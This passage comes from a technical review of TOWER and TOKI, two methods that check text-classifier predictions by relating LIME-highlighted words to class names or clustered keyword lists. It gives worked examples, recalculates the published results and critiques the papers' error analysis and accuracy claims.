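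TOWER takes a text, a classifier and the predicted class, whose name must be a single word. It then works in four steps:

1. Run LIME with 5,000 altered copies of the text. Drop words with negative importance scores, since they count towards other classes, and keep only the top 5 or 10 of the rest. One setting also drops words that score below 0.05.
2. Compute each remaining word's similarity to the class name with five embedding methods: FastText, GloVe, NNLM, Swivel and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).
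3. Compare each similarity with a threshold for that method. A word is "related" above the threshold and "unrelated" below it, but "undefined" if the similarity is too close to the threshold. This undefined band extends 0.07 on either side of the threshold, or is switched off.
4. Combine the results of the five methods for each word, then combine the words into a verdict of trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined.

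In step 4, TOWER can record the share of methods that gave each answer (aggregation) or keep only the most common answer (voting). It can also give more weight to embedding methods that did better at telling synonyms from random pairs.

Cho and colleagues then consider three ways to combine the words' results. Averaging takes their mean, plurality picks the largest of the three means, and sufficiency passes the prediction if at least one word is related to the class. They include sufficiency because earlier research suggests that people may need only one reason to trust something.

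In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels a news story "sports". LIME gives "coach" a score of 0.21, "match" 0.17, "injury" 0.12, "Reuters" 0.09, "Tuesday" 0.03 and "shares" −0.04. TOWER drops "shares" because its score is negative and "Tuesday" because its score is below 0.05. The table shows, for each method, how far each remaining word's similarity to "sports" is above or below the threshold. The undefined band extends 0.07 on either side of the threshold.

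| Word | FastText | GloVe | NNLM | Swivel | USE | Related / unrelated / undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coach | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.05 | 0.8 / 0 / 0.2 |
| match | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
| injury | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.11 | 0 / 0.8 / 0.2 |
| Reuters | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.18 | 0 / 1 / 0 |

The averages are 0.35 for trustworthy, 0.50 for untrustworthy and 0.15 for undefined, so the plurality rule flags the prediction. The sufficiency rule passes it because "coach" is related to "sports". The sufficiency rule would also pass a newsgroup prediction based mostly on "Posting" and "Host" if "church" were also on the list.

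A person would probably accept this prediction. "Coach" and "match" account for nearly two thirds of the importance that remains after filtering, but TOWER ignores the scores after step 1, so "Reuters" counts as much as "coach". "Injury" also fails, although it is a natural word in a sports story.

### A threshold learned from synonyms

To set the thresholds, Cho and colleagues took the 1,000 most common English words according to WordNet and looked up their synonyms in the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The resulting 32,000 pairs served as examples of related words. For examples of unrelated words, they paired the original 1,000 words at random another 32,000 times, avoiding synonyms. They then searched for the threshold that balances precision and recall for each embedding method. Precision is the share of pairs above the threshold that are synonyms, and recall is the share of synonym pairs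 that are above it.

The two are equal when as many random pairs lie above the threshold as synonym pairs lie below it. With equal numbers of synonym and random pairs, half of all the pairs then lie above the threshold, so the threshold is the median.

Suppose four synonym pairs have similarities of 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20, and four random pairs have 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The median of all eight is 0.25, and using it as the threshold gives a precision and recall of 3/4. If "coach" and "sports" have a similarity of 0.22, TOWER counts them as unrelated (ignoring the undefined band), although they are closer than three of the four random pairs. The procedure would not correct this because its examples include no related pairs that aren't synonyms.

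Tung and colleagues reuse the method in TOKI and state its premise that synonyms are a way to find related pairs. Synonyms are related in Budanitsky and Hirst's sense, but they are the easiest cases, and some researchers don't count them as strongly related. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) scores word pairs for similarity and relatedness separately, and its scoring instructions give synonyms high similarity but low relatedness. "Buyer" and "seller", who play different roles in the same event, get a relatedness of 0.65 to 0.80, while "hot" and "cold" get 0.30 to 0.45.

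The thresholds may not be too strict, because an average of 32 synonyms per word suggests that many are loose synonyms or belong to different senses of the word, and such pairs would lower the median. But a threshold meant for relatedness should be set on pairs like "injury" and "sports", or at least tested on them.

### Noise as a stand-in for bad reasons

TOWER has 96 possible configurations, from five settings with two options each and three ways of combining the words. To choose among them, Cho and colleagues needed predictions known to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Because human labels are expensive, they instead assumed that a classifier's explanations become less trustworthy in proportion to the noise in its training data.

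They trained four kinds of simple classifier on five datasets, adding noise to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training texts. They used three types of noise on every dataset and a fourth only on 20 Newsgroups, which makes 64 combinations of classifier, dataset and noise type. With five noise levels and five training runs at each level, this gave about 1,600 models. For each type of noise, the test set contained a clean and a noisy version of every text.

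They ran TOWER on the correct predictions, calculated an average trustworthiness score at each noise level and fitted a line through the five scores. The slopes in the table use the share of trustworthy verdicts among those that were trustworthy or untrustworthy. A slope of −0.428 means that the fitted share fell by 0.428 from no noise to full noise.

| Noise | What changed in the training texts | Range of slopes | Mean slope |
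|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sentence | A random Wikipedia sentence, the same for every text in a class, added at the end | −0.567 to −0.070 | −0.31 |
| Wrong labels | The class replaced by another at random | −0.425 to −0.030 | −0.20 |
| Headers | Newsgroup headers and footers put back in | −0.129 to 0.012 | −0.07 |
| Missing words | 30% to 70% of the words removed | −0.044 to 0.220 | 0.02 |

The slope of −0.428 comes from decision trees trained on 20 Newsgroups with planted sentences. Decision trees trained on the same dataset with missing words instead had a slope of 0.220, so their explanations seemed to become more trustworthy as noise increased.

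The planted sentences are the best part of the experiment because they create a real shortcut, and TOWER's score fell in all 20 combinations of classifier and dataset. Cho and colleagues counted only predictions that were correct at every noise level, so a drop in accuracy can't explain the decline. But the task is easy for TOWER, because a sentence from a random Wikipedia article will rarely contain words related to the class.

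The results for missing words undermine the experiment's assumption that noise always makes explanations less trustworthy. If it did, these slopes should be negative too. Cho and colleagues sensibly explain that they aren't because removing words makes a classifier less accurate but need not change which words it uses when it is right. The amount of noise alone therefore doesn't indicate how trustworthy the explanations are. Cho and colleagues also conclude that planted sentences represent untrustworthiness better than the other types of noise, provided that TOWER's verdicts are accurate. This is circular, because the noise was supposed to test whether the verdicts are accurate.

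Cho and colleagues also used the planted sentences to choose TOWER's configuration. They compared 48 ways of analysing the slopes (96 for 20 Newsgroups) and picked the one whose rankings varied least between different slope calculations. The comparison counted only the planted sentences, so they chose the configuration that was best at detecting irrelevant Wikipedia sentences.

Headers are the most realistic noise, since they caused the original problem with "Posting", but they barely changed the TOWER score. The steepest slope was −0.129, and for naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, the score rose slightly. One possible reason is that headers include subject lines, which may contain words related to the topic.

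### TOWER and human labels

Cho and colleagues then ran the chosen configuration on predictions by pretrained classifiers and compared its results with their own labels for 328 of those predictions.

| Verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Untrustworthy | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The annotators agreed that 92% of the predictions TOWER passed were trustworthy. But they considered 89% of all the predictions trustworthy, so passing every prediction would have done almost as well on this measure. TOWER passed only 40% of the predictions they considered trustworthy, and they agreed with only 14% of its flags.

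The paper's error analysis contains a mistake. It counts 63 cases in which TOWER and the annotators gave opposite verdicts, excluding any that either labelled undefined, and reports that TOWER wrongly labelled 60 of these trustworthy. But the annotators labelled only 21 predictions untrustworthy, and a recall of 0.48 means that TOWER correctly flagged 10 of them, so it can have wrongly labelled at most 11 trustworthy.

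The figures make sense if the 60 were falsely labelled *untrustworthy*. The counts below reproduce the precision, the recall and the paper's total of 198 errors, although a few counts could be off by one or two.

| Annotators' label | TOWER: trustworthy | TOWER: untrustworthy | TOWER: undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (293) | 117 | 60 | 116 |
| Untrustworthy (21) | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Undefined (14) | 7 | 4 | 3 |

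This also fits Cho and colleagues' remark that TOWER is biased against calling predictions trustworthy. About 80% of its flags were false alarms, and it reached no decision on almost 40% of the predictions.

TOWER's verdicts still have some value. Annotators considered about 2% of the predictions it passed untrustworthy, compared with 6% of those it left undefined and 14% of those it flagged. These percentages are in the right order, but they are very rough because they are based on 3, 8 and 10 untrustworthy predictions.

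The sample was balanced across TOWER's three verdicts, which distorts recall but leaves precision about the same. If TOWER had passed 60% of the original 8,000 predictions, flagged 10% and left 30% undefined, the percentages in the table would give it a recall on those 8,000 of about 0.61 for trustworthy predictions and 0.29 for untrustworthy ones. It would look less strict than it does on the balanced sample, but it would also miss a larger share of the untrustworthy predictions.

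### Broad class names

Cho and colleagues suspect that TOWER does worse when the name of a class is general, because it is harder to relate words to a more general name. Of the 63 opposite verdicts, 32 came from the three datasets with the classes "positive" and "negative". Among the rest, the most common classes were "joy", "sports", "science", "sadness" and "health".

These counts hardly support the explanation, though it is plausible. The three sentiment datasets contain 140 of the 314 predictions that annotators labelled trustworthy or untrustworthy. If the 63 errors were spread evenly across these predictions, about 28 would come from the sentiment datasets, only four fewer than the actual number. The count also leaves out any sentiment predictions that TOWER left undefined, and there may be many.

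A later experiment shows more clearly that class names are a weak basis for comparison. Tung and colleagues tested a version of TOKI that compares highlighted words directly with the class name, as TOWER does. These are its results with LIME:

| Set | Trustworthy predictions passed | Untrustworthy predictions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 21% | 9% |
| CAMS | 34% | 45% |
| HateXplain | 1% | 2% |
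| Software issues | about 10% | 51% |
| TOKI's own set | 40% | 53% |

(For the software issues, Tung and colleagues print a sensitivity of 0.010, or 1%. The accuracy and precision beside it imply about 0.10, so a zero has probably slipped in.)

In four of the five sets, the check passed untrustworthy predictions more often than trustworthy ones, although the difference on HateXplain is negligible. TOKI's own set has only 19 untrustworthy predictions and the software issues set has 45, but CAMS has 739, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference there. This may be partly because the CAMS labels depend on overlap with marked passages, and a passage like "the company let me go" contains several words that have little to do with "jobs and careers" on their own.

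On HateXplain, the check rejected almost everything. In one hate speech detection example with the classes "toxic" and "normal", the name "normal" is especially difficult because it means only that a post isn't hateful. A harmless post about gardening may contain no word related to "normal". The same problem would arise for "not spam" or "other". A better embedding wouldn't help, because the name doesn't describe what the texts in the class have in common.

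Cho and colleagues suggest replacing the class name with words that describe the class in more detail, such as a definition. They also suggest accounting for importance scores, the names of the other classes, and phrases like "not good". A definition would probably connect "injury" to "sports" more easily than the name alone, but someone would have to write one for every class. Tung and colleagues instead collect keywords for each class from the classifier's own explanations.

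## Comparing highlighted words with a list of keywords for the class

Tung and colleagues explain that comparing each word with the class name isn't enough, because some words are only indirectly related to the class. For example, "extension" doesn't seem related to "computer", but it is closely connected with "file", and "file" with "computer". They expect such words to form clusters around others that are directly related to the class. A program that looks for whole clusters near the class name might therefore accept words that it would reject one at a time.

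Tung and colleagues built their system TOKI, short for Trustworthiness Oracle through Keyword Identification, on this idea. They released the paper in October 2024 and presented it at the software engineering conference FSE in June 2025. TOKI compiles a list of keywords for each class once per classifier, then uses the lists to label predictions.

### Building the keyword list

The candidates for keywords come from the classifier's own explanations. For a class c, TOKI works in four steps:

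1. Run an explanation method such as LIME on the training texts of class c that the classifier labels correctly. If f is the classifier, X the training set and e(f, x) the list of top words and importance scores for a text x, this gives the set E = {e(f, x) : x in X, f(x) = c}, where c is also the true class of x.
2. Put every word from these explanations into a pool W. Each word enters once, with its score averaged over the explanations that contain it. If "coach" occurs in two explanations, with scores of 0.20 and 0.30, its average is 0.25.
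3. Turn the words into embeddings and group them by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each word on its own and keeps merging the closest groups. The merges form a tree, and TOKI cuts the tree at a distance threshold, so only groups closer than the threshold end up together.
4. Average the embeddings in each cluster and compute the cosine similarity between this mean and the class name. If it reaches a relatedness threshold, all the words in the cluster become keywords.

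In symbols, the last step is

K = ⋃ {Cᵢ : sim(mean(Cᵢ), c) ≥ θ},

where the Cᵢ are the clusters and θ is the relatedness threshold, which TOKI derives from synonym pairs much as TOWER does. The words left over, F = W \ K, are the non-keywords.

TOKI uses only correct predictions because the explanations of wrong ones may be meaningless. Tung and colleagues also assume that a classifier that has learned some invalid patterns has also learned some valid ones, so that the pool contains real keywords.

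The averaged scores don't affect the choice of keywords or the later verdicts. They matter only when TOKI is used for a separate purpose, finding inputs that change the classifier's label. A word that appeared in one explanation therefore counts as much as one that appeared in a thousand.

### Keywords for "sports"

Suppose a news classifier has a "sports" class with a pool of only five words. Imagine the words' embeddings as hands on a clock, with "sports" pointing to twelve. The numbers in this example are invented.

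| Word in the pool | Direction | Similarity to "sports" |
|---|---|---|
| coach | 20° to the right | 0.94 |
| match | 30° to the right | 0.87 |
| injury | 60° to the right | 0.50 |
| Tuesday | 70° to the left | 0.34 |
| Reuters | 80° to the left | 0.17 |

Let the distance between two words be one minus their cosine similarity, and let the distance threshold be 0.3. "Coach" and "injury" are 40° apart, so their similarity is 0.77 and their distance is 0.23. "Match" lies between them, so the three words form a cluster. "Tuesday" and "Reuters" form another. Every word in the first cluster is at least 90° from every word in the second, a distance of 1 or more, so the clusters stay separate.

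The mean of "coach", "match" and "injury" points 37° to the right and has a similarity of 0.80 to "sports". The mean of "Tuesday" and "Reuters" has a similarity of 0.26. With a relatedness threshold of 0.6, the keywords are "coach", "match" and "injury". "Injury" has a similarity of only 0.50 and would have failed on its own, but it is included because the mean of its cluster is above the threshold.

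### From keywords to a verdict

To check a prediction, TOKI takes the highlighted words and looks for each word's nearest neighbour in the pool of the predicted class. The word counts as related if that neighbour is a keyword:

r(w) = 1 if max sim(w, k) ≥ max sim(w, u), and 0 otherwise,

where k ranges over the keywords and u over the non-keywords. TOKI then adds up the importance scores s of the related and the unrelated words separately. The prediction passes if

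Σ s · r(w) ≥ Σ s · (1 − r(w)).

A word already in the pool is normally its own nearest neighbour, so TOKI in effect looks it up. The search matters when a word isn't in the pool.

For the sports story in the TOWER example, LIME gave "coach" a score of 0.21, "match" 0.17, "injury" 0.12, "Reuters" 0.09 and "Tuesday" 0.03. The scores of the related words add up to 0.50 and those of the unrelated words to 0.12, so the prediction passes. TOWER's plurality rule flagged it, partly because "injury" wasn't close enough to "sports" and partly because "Reuters" counted as much as "coach".

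Now suppose the classifier correctly labels another story "sports", but with these highlights:

| Word | Score | Nearest word in the pool | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 0.24 | Reuters | unrelated |
| referee | 0.16 | match | related |
| Monday | 0.10 | Tuesday | unrelated |

The related total is 0.16 and the unrelated total is 0.34, so TOKI flags the prediction. Most people would probably agree, since the classifier relied mainly on the name of a news agency.

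Using the scores improves on TOWER, but it makes the verdict depend on the length of the list. Suppose "terrible" scores 0.20 in a negative review and is followed by nine function words at 0.025 each. In a list of five words, "terrible" outweighs the other four by 0.20 to 0.10, so the prediction passes. In a list of ten, the other nine words total 0.225, so it fails. Tung and colleagues used lists of 5, 10 and 20 words for the predictions they labelled themselves, so the problem is also a practical one.

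The rule also passes a prediction when the scores tie. Omission gave every word in "A dull and boring film" a score of 0, and since 0 ≥ 0, TOKI would pass that prediction. That is the right verdict here, but TOKI would also pass a prediction that relied on two interchangeable words unrelated to the class, such as "Posting" and "Host".

### Six embedding methods

Embeddings inherit biases from the text they were trained on, so TOKI combines six methods: the five used by TOWER, plus BERT. Each method has its own relatedness threshold, and TOKI takes the most common answer, both when choosing keywords and when labelling predictions. For example, if four of the six methods put "injury" in a cluster close to "sports", it becomes a keyword. A three-to-three tie is possible with six methods, but TOWER's five can't tie if each gives one of two answers.

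FastText builds a word's embedding from fragments of its spelling, so it can handle misspelled and rare words, which are common in social media posts. The Universal Sentence Encoder and BERT can give a word different embeddings in different contexts, which could in principle separate the two meanings of "bank". But the pool has only one entry per word, and it's hard to see how one entry could represent both meanings.

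Voting helps only with mistakes that the methods don't share. All six learn from how people use words in text, and people use opposites in much the same way, so the methods may well make the same mistakes about opposites.

### What the keywords add

To measure the effect of the keywords, Tung and colleagues compared TOKI with the version that tests highlighted words directly against the class name. These are the results with LIME:

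| Set | Sensitivity with keywords | Sensitivity without | Specificity with keywords | Specificity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 0.974 | 0.209 | 0.638 | 0.915 |
| CAMS | 0.941 | 0.343 | 0.775 | 0.551 |
| HateXplain | 0.961 | 0.014 | 0.661 | 0.984 |
| TOKI's own set | 0.938 | 0.403 | 0.737 | 0.474 |

The versions differ greatly in sensitivity. On HateXplain, the version with keywords passes about 2,885 of the 3,002 trustworthy predictions, compared with about 42 for the version without them.

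On HateXplain, the keywords raised sensitivity but also let about 103 untrustworthy predictions through instead of 5. This still seems better overall, since a check that flags nearly everything is useless. On CAMS and on TOKI's own set, sensitivity and specificity both rose, although the rise in specificity on TOKI's set amounts to only 5 of 19 untrustworthy predictions.

The improvement also doesn't depend on LIME. The keywords raised sensitivity with both omission and gradients on all three datasets where Tung and colleagues tried these methods. The smallest gain was from 0.356 to 0.499, on CAMS with gradients.

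These results are strong evidence against using the class name alone, but weaker evidence for the idea about "file" and "extension". The simpler version lacks the pool, the clusters and the nearest-neighbour search, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The simpler version also keeps the threshold learned from synonyms, and few of the highlighted words in HateXplain can have reached it. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost sensitivity without any keywords.

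A fairer test of clustering would keep the pool and the nearest-neighbour search but choose the keywords by comparing each pool word with the class name separately. In the clock example, "injury" would no longer be a keyword and nothing else would change. If this version did nearly as well as TOKI, most of the benefit would come from using a list of words instead of the class name alone.

### The distance threshold

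The distance threshold controls cluster size, and a developer has to set it by hand. Tung and colleagues compared the G-means of different values with LIME. The best value was between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the classifier, and they chose 0.3. Above 0.6 the G-mean dropped sharply, because TOKI then treated all words as keywords and tended to pass predictions.

The clock example suggests why very large clusters make everything a keyword instead of nothing. If all five words were in one cluster, those on the left and right would largely cancel out, and their mean would point only 4° away from "sports". The mean's similarity to "sports" would be almost 1, higher than that of any word in the cluster, so "Reuters" would become a keyword.

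Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but averaging has a similar effect there. Take n arrows of length 1, whose average similarity to the class name is m and whose average similarity to one another is r. The similarity between their mean and the class name is

m / √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) · r).

For 100 words with an average similarity of 0.15 to the class name, the similarity between the cluster's mean and the class name is 0.18 if the cluster is tight (r = 0.7) and 0.45 if it is loose (r = 0.1). So a loose cluster can look three times as related to the class as its average member. TOKI sets its relatedness threshold using pairs of single words, which makes it too lenient for the mean of a large, loose cluster. This probably causes the problem above 0.6.

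At a distance threshold of 0.3, clusters are tight and the distortion is small. But Tung and colleagues chose 0.3 using the same labelled predictions on which they then scored TOKI, while the version without keywords has no distance threshold to adjust. This gives TOKI some advantage, though surely not enough to explain a difference between 0.961 and 0.014. Choosing the threshold is a bigger problem for a developer with a new classifier, because the best value varied between classifiers and the developer cannot check whether 0.3 suits the new one without human labels.

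### Running time

TOKI has to explain thousands of training texts before it can label anything. Tung and colleagues ran it on a MacBook with an M3 Pro chip. With LIME, it took the following times:

| Set | Training texts | Hours to find keywords | Predictions checked | Hours to label them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 2,509 | 1.4 | 358 | 0.3 |
| CAMS | 2,158 | 55 | 1,945 | 62 |
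| HateXplain | 2,364 | 98 | 3,306 | 129 |
| TOKI's own set | 12,000 | 313 | 245 | 6.6 |

This set covers six classifiers, with 2,000 training texts for each, so finding the keywords took about 52 hours per classifier. Nguyen's classifiers are small networks and much faster to run.

Comparing highlighted words with the keyword pool takes hardly any time. On the paper's own dataset, labelling all 245 predictions took 43 seconds longer than with the version without keywords. LIME accounts for the rest of the running time. Finding the keywords for CAMS took 8.3 hours with omission and 39 minutes with gradients.

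Reading word lists by hand also requires LIME, so the fair comparison is between the time TOKI takes to find keywords and the time a person takes to read the lists. At 22 seconds per explanation, the time workers needed in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, someone could read the own set's 245 lists in about an hour and a half, while finding the keywords took 313 hours of computing. Computing is cheap and the keywords can be reused, so TOKI still makes sense for a classifier whose predictions need constant checking. But a developer who retrains the classifier should rebuild the keyword lists, because the new version may rely on different words. Reading is easier for a one-off check of a few hundred predictions.

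### Spurious keywords

Tung and colleagues describe the keywords as indicating what a classifier should rely on, but the candidates are all words that this classifier does rely on. Comparing them with the class name is supposed to remove the spurious ones. This works if a spurious word is far from the class name and clusters with others like it. For example, "Posting" would presumably cluster with "Host" and other header words, and the mean of that cluster is unlikely to be close to "atheism".

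TOKI may miss other shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the newsgroup classifier also relied on the names of frequent posters. Suppose one of them was called Matthew and usually wrote to the Christianity group. Embeddings would probably place his name near "Luke" and "gospel", so it would join their cluster and become a keyword for "Christianity". TOKI would then pass a prediction based entirely on his signature. An ordinary surname would be more likely to end up among the non-keywords, so TOKI would be more likely to catch the shortcut.

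Researchers who train classifiers from keyword lists also have to choose which words to include. *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (2021) includes a case study with two classes, "International Business" and "Economy". When the only keyword for the second class was "economy", the classifier's accuracy was 70.7%. Automatically expanding the list to 16 words raised accuracy to 79.3% but added ambiguous words like "purchases" and "growth". Cutting the list to five words, including "economist" and "recovery", raised accuracy to 81.7%.

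The result supports using keywords, since most of the gain came from having more than the class name. But "growth" is related to international business as well as to the economy, and a test of relatedness to one class can't detect that overlap. TOKI chooses the keywords for each class separately, so the same word can be a keyword for both classes.

One practical remedy is for a developer to read the keyword lists. If the list for "Christianity" includes "Matthew", the developer can check which texts the word came from. This still requires a human reader, but only once per classifier instead of once per prediction.

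### Words unlike anything in the pool

A word's nearest neighbour may still be very far away. If "soup" points 165° to the right on the clock, almost opposite "sports", it is 105° from "injury" and 115° from "Reuters". Its nearest neighbour is therefore "injury", so TOKI classifies "soup" as related to sports. With real embeddings, a word might have a similarity of 0.12 to the closest keyword and 0.11 to the closest non-keyword. TOKI would classify it as related and add its full importance score to the related side.

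TOWER can leave unfamiliar words undefined, but TOKI's rule always counts them as either related or unrelated. The result for an unfamiliar word therefore depends on which words are in the pool. If 300 of 1,000 pool words are keywords and an unfamiliar word is equally likely to land nearest to any of them, it has a 30% chance of counting as related. With 700 keywords, the chance would be 70%. An easy fix would be to set a minimum similarity below which a word counts as undefined.

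TOKI can make mistakes with opposites even when the nearest neighbour is close. For example, if the word nearest to "dreadful" in the pool for "positive" is another strong judgment, such as "wonderful", TOKI counts "dreadful" as a reason for predicting "positive".

Unfamiliar words should be uncommon when new texts resemble the training data. They become more common when a developer uses the classifier on another kind of text, which is also when the developer most needs the check to be right.

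### Class names that carry little meaning

TOKI still uses the class name to decide which clusters to keep. Suppose a classifier sorts the entries in an issue tracker into "bug" and "non-bug". Neither name helps much in choosing clusters. General-purpose embeddings may place "bug" closer to insects than to "crash" or "exception". "Non-bug" covers feature requests, questions and anything else that isn't a bug report, but its closest clusters are presumably the same as those for "bug". If the classifier correctly labels a feature request "non-bug", TOKI could then flag the prediction when it is based on "add" and "support", and pass it when it is based on "crash".

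In TOKI, a poor keyword list affects every prediction of the class. If no cluster reaches the relatedness threshold, the class has no keywords, so all highlighted words count as unrelated and TOKI flags every prediction. If one large, vague cluster just reaches the threshold, nearly every prediction passes. Vague class names also cause errors in TOWER, but it compares each word with the name separately, so an error about one word doesn't affect the others.

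The obvious remedy is to give the program more than one starting word. *Text Classification Using Label Names Only* (2020), which trains classifiers from the names of the classes, found that one word was enough in most cases but used two or three when the name was too general, such as "river", "lake" and "mountain" for "natural place". A developer could similarly use words like "feature", "request" and "question" for "non-bug".

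How well this comparison works probably depends on the class. *A Corpus-Based Approach for Building Semantic Lexicons* describes an early attempt to grow a category's word list from a few examples. The method found many good words for locations from starting words like "city", "town" and "province", but only a few new ones for businesses, such as "hotel" and "restaurant", from words like "store", "shop" and "market". Extra starting words tended to help, but ten weren't much better than five.

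A vague class name may not always make the check fail. TOKI passed 96% of the trustworthy predictions in HateXplain, where one of the classes is named "normal". But Tung and colleagues don't give separate results for each class, so this average could come mostly from posts labelled "toxic", a name with a much clearer meaning.

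## How far the automated verdicts agree with human labels

Keywords let TOKI pass most of the predictions that people accept. Before relying on its verdicts, a developer also needs to know how many bad predictions it passes and how many of its flags are false alarms. The number of false alarms per useful flag depends heavily on how rare bad predictions are. The share of bad predictions ranges from 2% to 38% across the five sets in TOKI's benchmark.

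The table gives Tung and colleagues' results with LIME. The last column is for Naive, the baseline that passes a prediction if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.9.

| Set | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | G-mean | Naive's G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 0.930 | 0.974 | 0.638 | 0.789 | 0.533 |
| CAMS | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.775 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| HateXplain | 0.933 | 0.961 | 0.661 | 0.797 | 0.624 |
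| Software issues | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.689 | 0.815 | 0.438 |
| TOKI's own set | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.737 | 0.831 | 0.312 |

(Naive's G-mean for the software issues is the corrected figure.)

TOKI wrongly flags 3% to 6% of the trustworthy predictions but misses 22% to 36% of the untrustworthy ones. It has a higher G-mean than Naive on every set.

CAMS has the lowest accuracy in the table but the highest G-mean. In the other sets, at least 87% of the predictions are trustworthy, so accuracy mostly reflects how often TOKI judges those correctly. More than a third of the predictions in CAMS are untrustworthy, so TOKI's mistakes on them lower its accuracy much more than in the other sets.

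### A rule that passes everything

Tung and colleagues don't compare TOKI with the simplest rule, which calls every prediction trustworthy. That rule's accuracy is the share of trustworthy predictions in each set. For CAMS, this is 1,206/1,945, or 0.620.

| Set | Accuracy of passing everything | TOKI's accuracy | Naive's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 0.869 | 0.930 | 0.771 |
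| CAMS | 0.620 | 0.878 | 0.615 |
| HateXplain | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.641 |
| Software issues | 0.980 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| TOKI's own set | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.861 |

The rule beats Naive on all five sets. It also beats TOKI on the software issues and ties with it on TOKI's own set.

The tie is exact. On its own set of 245 predictions, TOKI makes 19 mistakes, of which 14 are false alarms and 5 are untrustworthy predictions that it passes. The rule also makes 19 mistakes, one for each untrustworthy prediction. In general, each correct flag gives TOKI one more right verdict than the rule, and each false alarm gives it one fewer. The difference in accuracy is therefore

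(correct flags − false alarms) / number of predictions.

On the software issues, TOKI has 31 correct flags and about 80 false alarms, so its accuracy is lower than the rule's by 49/2,232, or 0.022. A check is more accurate than the rule only if more than half of its flags are correct.

Accuracy is a poor standard for a tool meant to find rare problems, because it gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed problem. A false alarm may take a reviewer only 22 seconds to read (the average in the repair experiment), while a missed shortcut may make a classifier fail after its release. On the software issues, TOKI is the better choice if missing one untrustworthy prediction is worse than about 2.6 false alarms (80/31). Most uses seem to meet this condition easily. Naive has 9 correct flags and about 90 false alarms on the same set, so a miss would have to be as bad as about ten false alarms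 to justify using it.

The rule scores zero on every set in both G-mean and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Calculated from the label counts and published rates, TOKI's kappa is 0.73 on CAMS, 0.67 on Nguyen's posts and reviews, 0.61 on HateXplain, 0.55 on its own set and 0.38 on the software issues. Naive's kappa ranges from 0.03 to 0.25.

TOKI's kappa of 0.55 means that it agrees with the human labels much more often than chance would predict. We don't know how close this is to the best possible score, because we don't know how well the annotators agreed with each other. TOKI is nearly as good as a second careful reader if two such readers would reach a kappa of only 0.6 on these predictions, but far worse if they would reach 0.9.

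### The worth of a flag

Someone who reads only the flagged predictions will want to know what share of them are really untrustworthy. They can calculate this by combining sensitivity and specificity with the label counts.

On TOKI's own set, people labelled 226 predictions trustworthy and 19 untrustworthy. TOKI flagged 73.7% of the untrustworthy predictions (14) and 6.2% of the trustworthy ones (also 14) as untrustworthy, so half of its 28 flags were correct. On CAMS, which has 1,206 trustworthy and 739 untrustworthy predictions, it flagged 77.5% of the untrustworthy ones (573) and 5.9% of the trustworthy ones (71), so 573 of its 644 flags (89%) were correct.

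| Set | Predictions flagged | Correct flags | Untrustworthy predictions among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 38 | 30 (79%) | 17 of 320 (5%) |
| CAMS | 644 | 573 (89%) | 166 of 1,301 (13%) |
| HateXplain | 318 | 201 (63%) | 103 of 2,988 (3%) |
| Software issues | about 111 | 31 (28%) | 14 of about 2,121 (0.7%) |
| TOKI's own set | 28 | 14 (50%) | 5 of 217 (2%) |

A flag on CAMS is right nine times out of ten, while a flag on the software issues is wrong more than seven times out of ten. This isn't because TOKI works better on CAMS. If u is the share of untrustworthy predictions in a set, the share of correct flags is

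specificity × u / (specificity × u + (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − u)).

If only 2% of predictions on CAMS were untrustworthy, as in the software issues, TOKI's sensitivity and specificity on CAMS would give a precision of 21% (0.0155/0.0733). That is lower than the 28% TOKI achieved on the software issues. The difference in precision between the two sets comes from how common untrustworthy predictions are.

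The formula also helps a developer estimate what share of flags will be right for a new classifier. With the rates from TOKI's own set, 75% of flags would be right if 20% of correct predictions were untrustworthy, but only 11% would be right if 1% were untrustworthy. A developer usually doesn't know beforehand how many correct predictions are untrustworthy, but reading a few dozen flagged cases gives a rough idea of how many flags are worth following up.

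Even flags that are usually wrong can save reviewers time. Reading all 2,232 software issues at 22 seconds each would take almost 14 hours. A reviewer who read only the 111 flagged ones would find 31 of the 45 untrustworthy predictions in about 41 minutes. A random sample of 111 would contain about two. On TOKI's own set, a reviewer would find 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions in ten minutes, while finding all 19 would take an hour and a half. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, annotators agreed with only 14% of TOWER's flags.

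The savings differ for a system that makes predictions all day. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 correct predictions a day, 2% of them untrustworthy, and TOKI has the same rates as on its own set. It would catch about 147 of the 200 untrustworthy predictions and miss 53. It would also raise about 608 false alarms, and reading all 755 flags would take more than four and a half hours every day. Few organisations would pay for that indefinitely. They would be more likely to read the flags for a week, fix what they found and then switch to reading samples.

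### The claim of 142% higher accuracy

In their abstract, Tung and colleagues claim that TOKI achieves "142% higher accuracy" than Naive, the baseline that uses only confidence. This can't be right for accuracy on any of the five sets, because Naive's lowest accuracy is 0.615, on CAMS, and a perfect check would be only 63% higher.

The actual gains follow from the accuracies above. On HateXplain, for example, 0.933/0.641 is 1.46, a gain of 46%.

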